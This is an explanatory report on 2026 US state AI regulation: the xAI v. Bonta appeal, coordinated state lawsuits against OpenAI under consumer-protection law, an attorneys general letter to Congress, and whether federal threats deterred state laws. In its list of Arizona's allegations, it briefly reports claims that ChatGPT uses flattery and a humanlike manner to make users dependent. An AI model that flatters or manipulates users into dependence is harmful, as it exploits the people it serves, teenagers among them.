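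The judges could affirm his ruling simply because xAI offered too little evidence, but a broader decision could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a win for xAI under strict scrutiny would endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The title goes too far, because a Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal trial courts in California but not in Illinois or New York, although judges there might find it persuasive.

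The other laws also require different information. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that a disclosure law is safer when it requires a company to provide facts rather than judgments, especially on contested subjects. A list of data sources is mostly factual, while a safety framework involves more judgment because a developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk. Illinois could answer that developers only have to describe their own policies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law on social media reports but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

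The United States is not known to have filed anything in *xAI v. Bonta*. It had not joined as a party by late April, since PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes the Colorado intervention as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. An amicus brief supporting xAI would have been due in late May, a week after xAI's own brief. Amicus briefs supporting California were due on 22 July and came from groups such as Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A federal brief in such a closely watched appeal would probably have made the news, but only the full docket could confirm that none was filed.

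The department's apparent absence is a little surprising. Trump had told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and AB 2013 was an obvious candidate. The department couldn't join the case as it did in Colorado, because xAI made no equal protection claim, but it could still have filed a brief. It may have worried that a sweeping win for xAI would also weaken federal disclosure rules. House members have introduced a bill that would have the FTC set its own requirements on training data, and those could be vulnerable to xAI's argument too. The department's next natural opportunity to support xAI is a request for rehearing or an appeal to the Supreme Court.

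### Suing AI companies under general laws

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and want local juries to hear them. All but Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

The main accusation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and failing to protect children. The states rely mostly on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which apply to nearly every company that sells to consumers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Arizona accuses OpenAI of:

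- making false statements about safety, human oversight and whether its products suit teenagers;
- hiding design choices that make users dependent, such as a humanlike manner and flattery;
- selling an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks;
- offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
- failing to secure its test environments, which led to hacking incidents that it hid from consumers.

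Some states added other claims. Arkansas accuses OpenAI of negligence, creating a public nuisance, selling a defectively designed product and violating a state law on children's online privacy. Montana relies partly on its general privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online longer. Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents.

The December 2025 order probably does not cover these suits. The task force's job is to challenge "State AI laws", and a ban on deceiving customers hardly fits that description, because it would apply to OpenAI whatever the company sold. The suits also rely on existing laws, so to stop them the department would have to argue that a state cannot apply its ordinary consumer law to an AI company. That is much harder than arguing that a particular AI statute is invalid.

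The Civil Rights Act provision that the department used in Colorado applies only in federal court, but the department could still file a statement of interest in state court. Federal judges also usually refuse to interrupt a state's civil enforcement case while it is pending in state court, though some make an exception when the United States asks them to.

The distinction between an AI law and a general law could matter less when a judge chooses a remedy. The states are asking for penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt OpenAI's testing of advanced AI until it adopts specific safeguards. Such an injunction could burden OpenAI far more than publishing a safety framework under SB 315. The department might then argue that one state's court was regulating AI development for the whole country. OpenAI, as the defendant, could make the same argument.

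The administration has little political reason to side with OpenAI, since most of the attorneys general belong to the President's party and many of their claims concern children. The suits are also consistent with Blanche's view that existing laws are enough to govern AI. On the day the states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on security incidents and safeguards.

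### The attorneys general's letter to Congress

On 24 September 2026, three weeks before the OpenAI suits, 26 attorneys general from both parties wrote to House and Senate leaders asking Congress to regulate AI immediately. They cited recent incidents and possible threats to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They wanted companies to develop AI at an "intentional pace" and to build in safety and transparency from the start.

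They also asked Congress to preserve states' ability to oversee the industry. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison, who signed the letter, said that Congress should not preempt state AI regulation and that state attorneys general should have full authority to enforce the federal rules, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

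The signers agreed with the White House that AI needs a national law, but the White House wants that law to replace many state rules. Under Ellison's version, companies would have to follow state rules as well as federal ones, and attorneys general could enforce both.

### Whether the threat deterred states

In March, Loeb & Loeb warned that Trump's order could "chill state legislative action". The number of new laws can't show whether it did unless we also know how many laws states would have passed without the order. If 40 AI bills died in a legislature and 35 of them would have died anyway, the public record would show 40 failures but not which five failed because of the order.

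Legislators' explanations may be weak evidence of whether the threat of a federal lawsuit affected a bill. A sponsor who lacks the votes can blame the federal government instead of admitting it, and a legislator who does fear a lawsuit may prefer to cite cost or complexity. Some effects would occur before a bill becomes public, when a legislator decides not to introduce it or removes a provision from a draft that nobody else has seen.

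Enforcement is just as hard to judge, because an attorney general's decision not to investigate a company leaves no trace, and an agency may be inactive for reasons unrelated to Trump's order. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. State auditors found that the city received only two complaints in two years and missed at least 17 possible violations at 32 employers, the National Law Review reported. The city was neglecting its law well before Trump signed the order.

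Utah is the clearest known case of a state bill that stalled after federal opposition. It suggests that federal pressure is likely to work best on Republican legislators, who have more reason than Democrats to listen to the White House. The laws in Illinois and New York therefore do not show that legislators elsewhere felt equally free to regulate AI. But Republican attorneys general were willing to sue OpenAI, which suggests that their states were still interested in restraining AI companies.

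The threat of a lawsuit probably had a modest effect. Illinois passed the kind of law that the administration opposes, and the retreat from broad laws like Colorado's began before the order. The threat may also have weakened during the year, because the department is not known to have filed a suit of its own against any state over AI. A state considering a law might reasonably worry more about losing federal grants than about paying lawyers to defend the law.

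Better evidence could come from lawmakers' emails, where public-records laws make them available, or from the 2027 legislative sessions. If the Commerce Department publishes its list of "onerous" laws, researchers could compare how bills resembling those laws fared against other AI bills in the same states.
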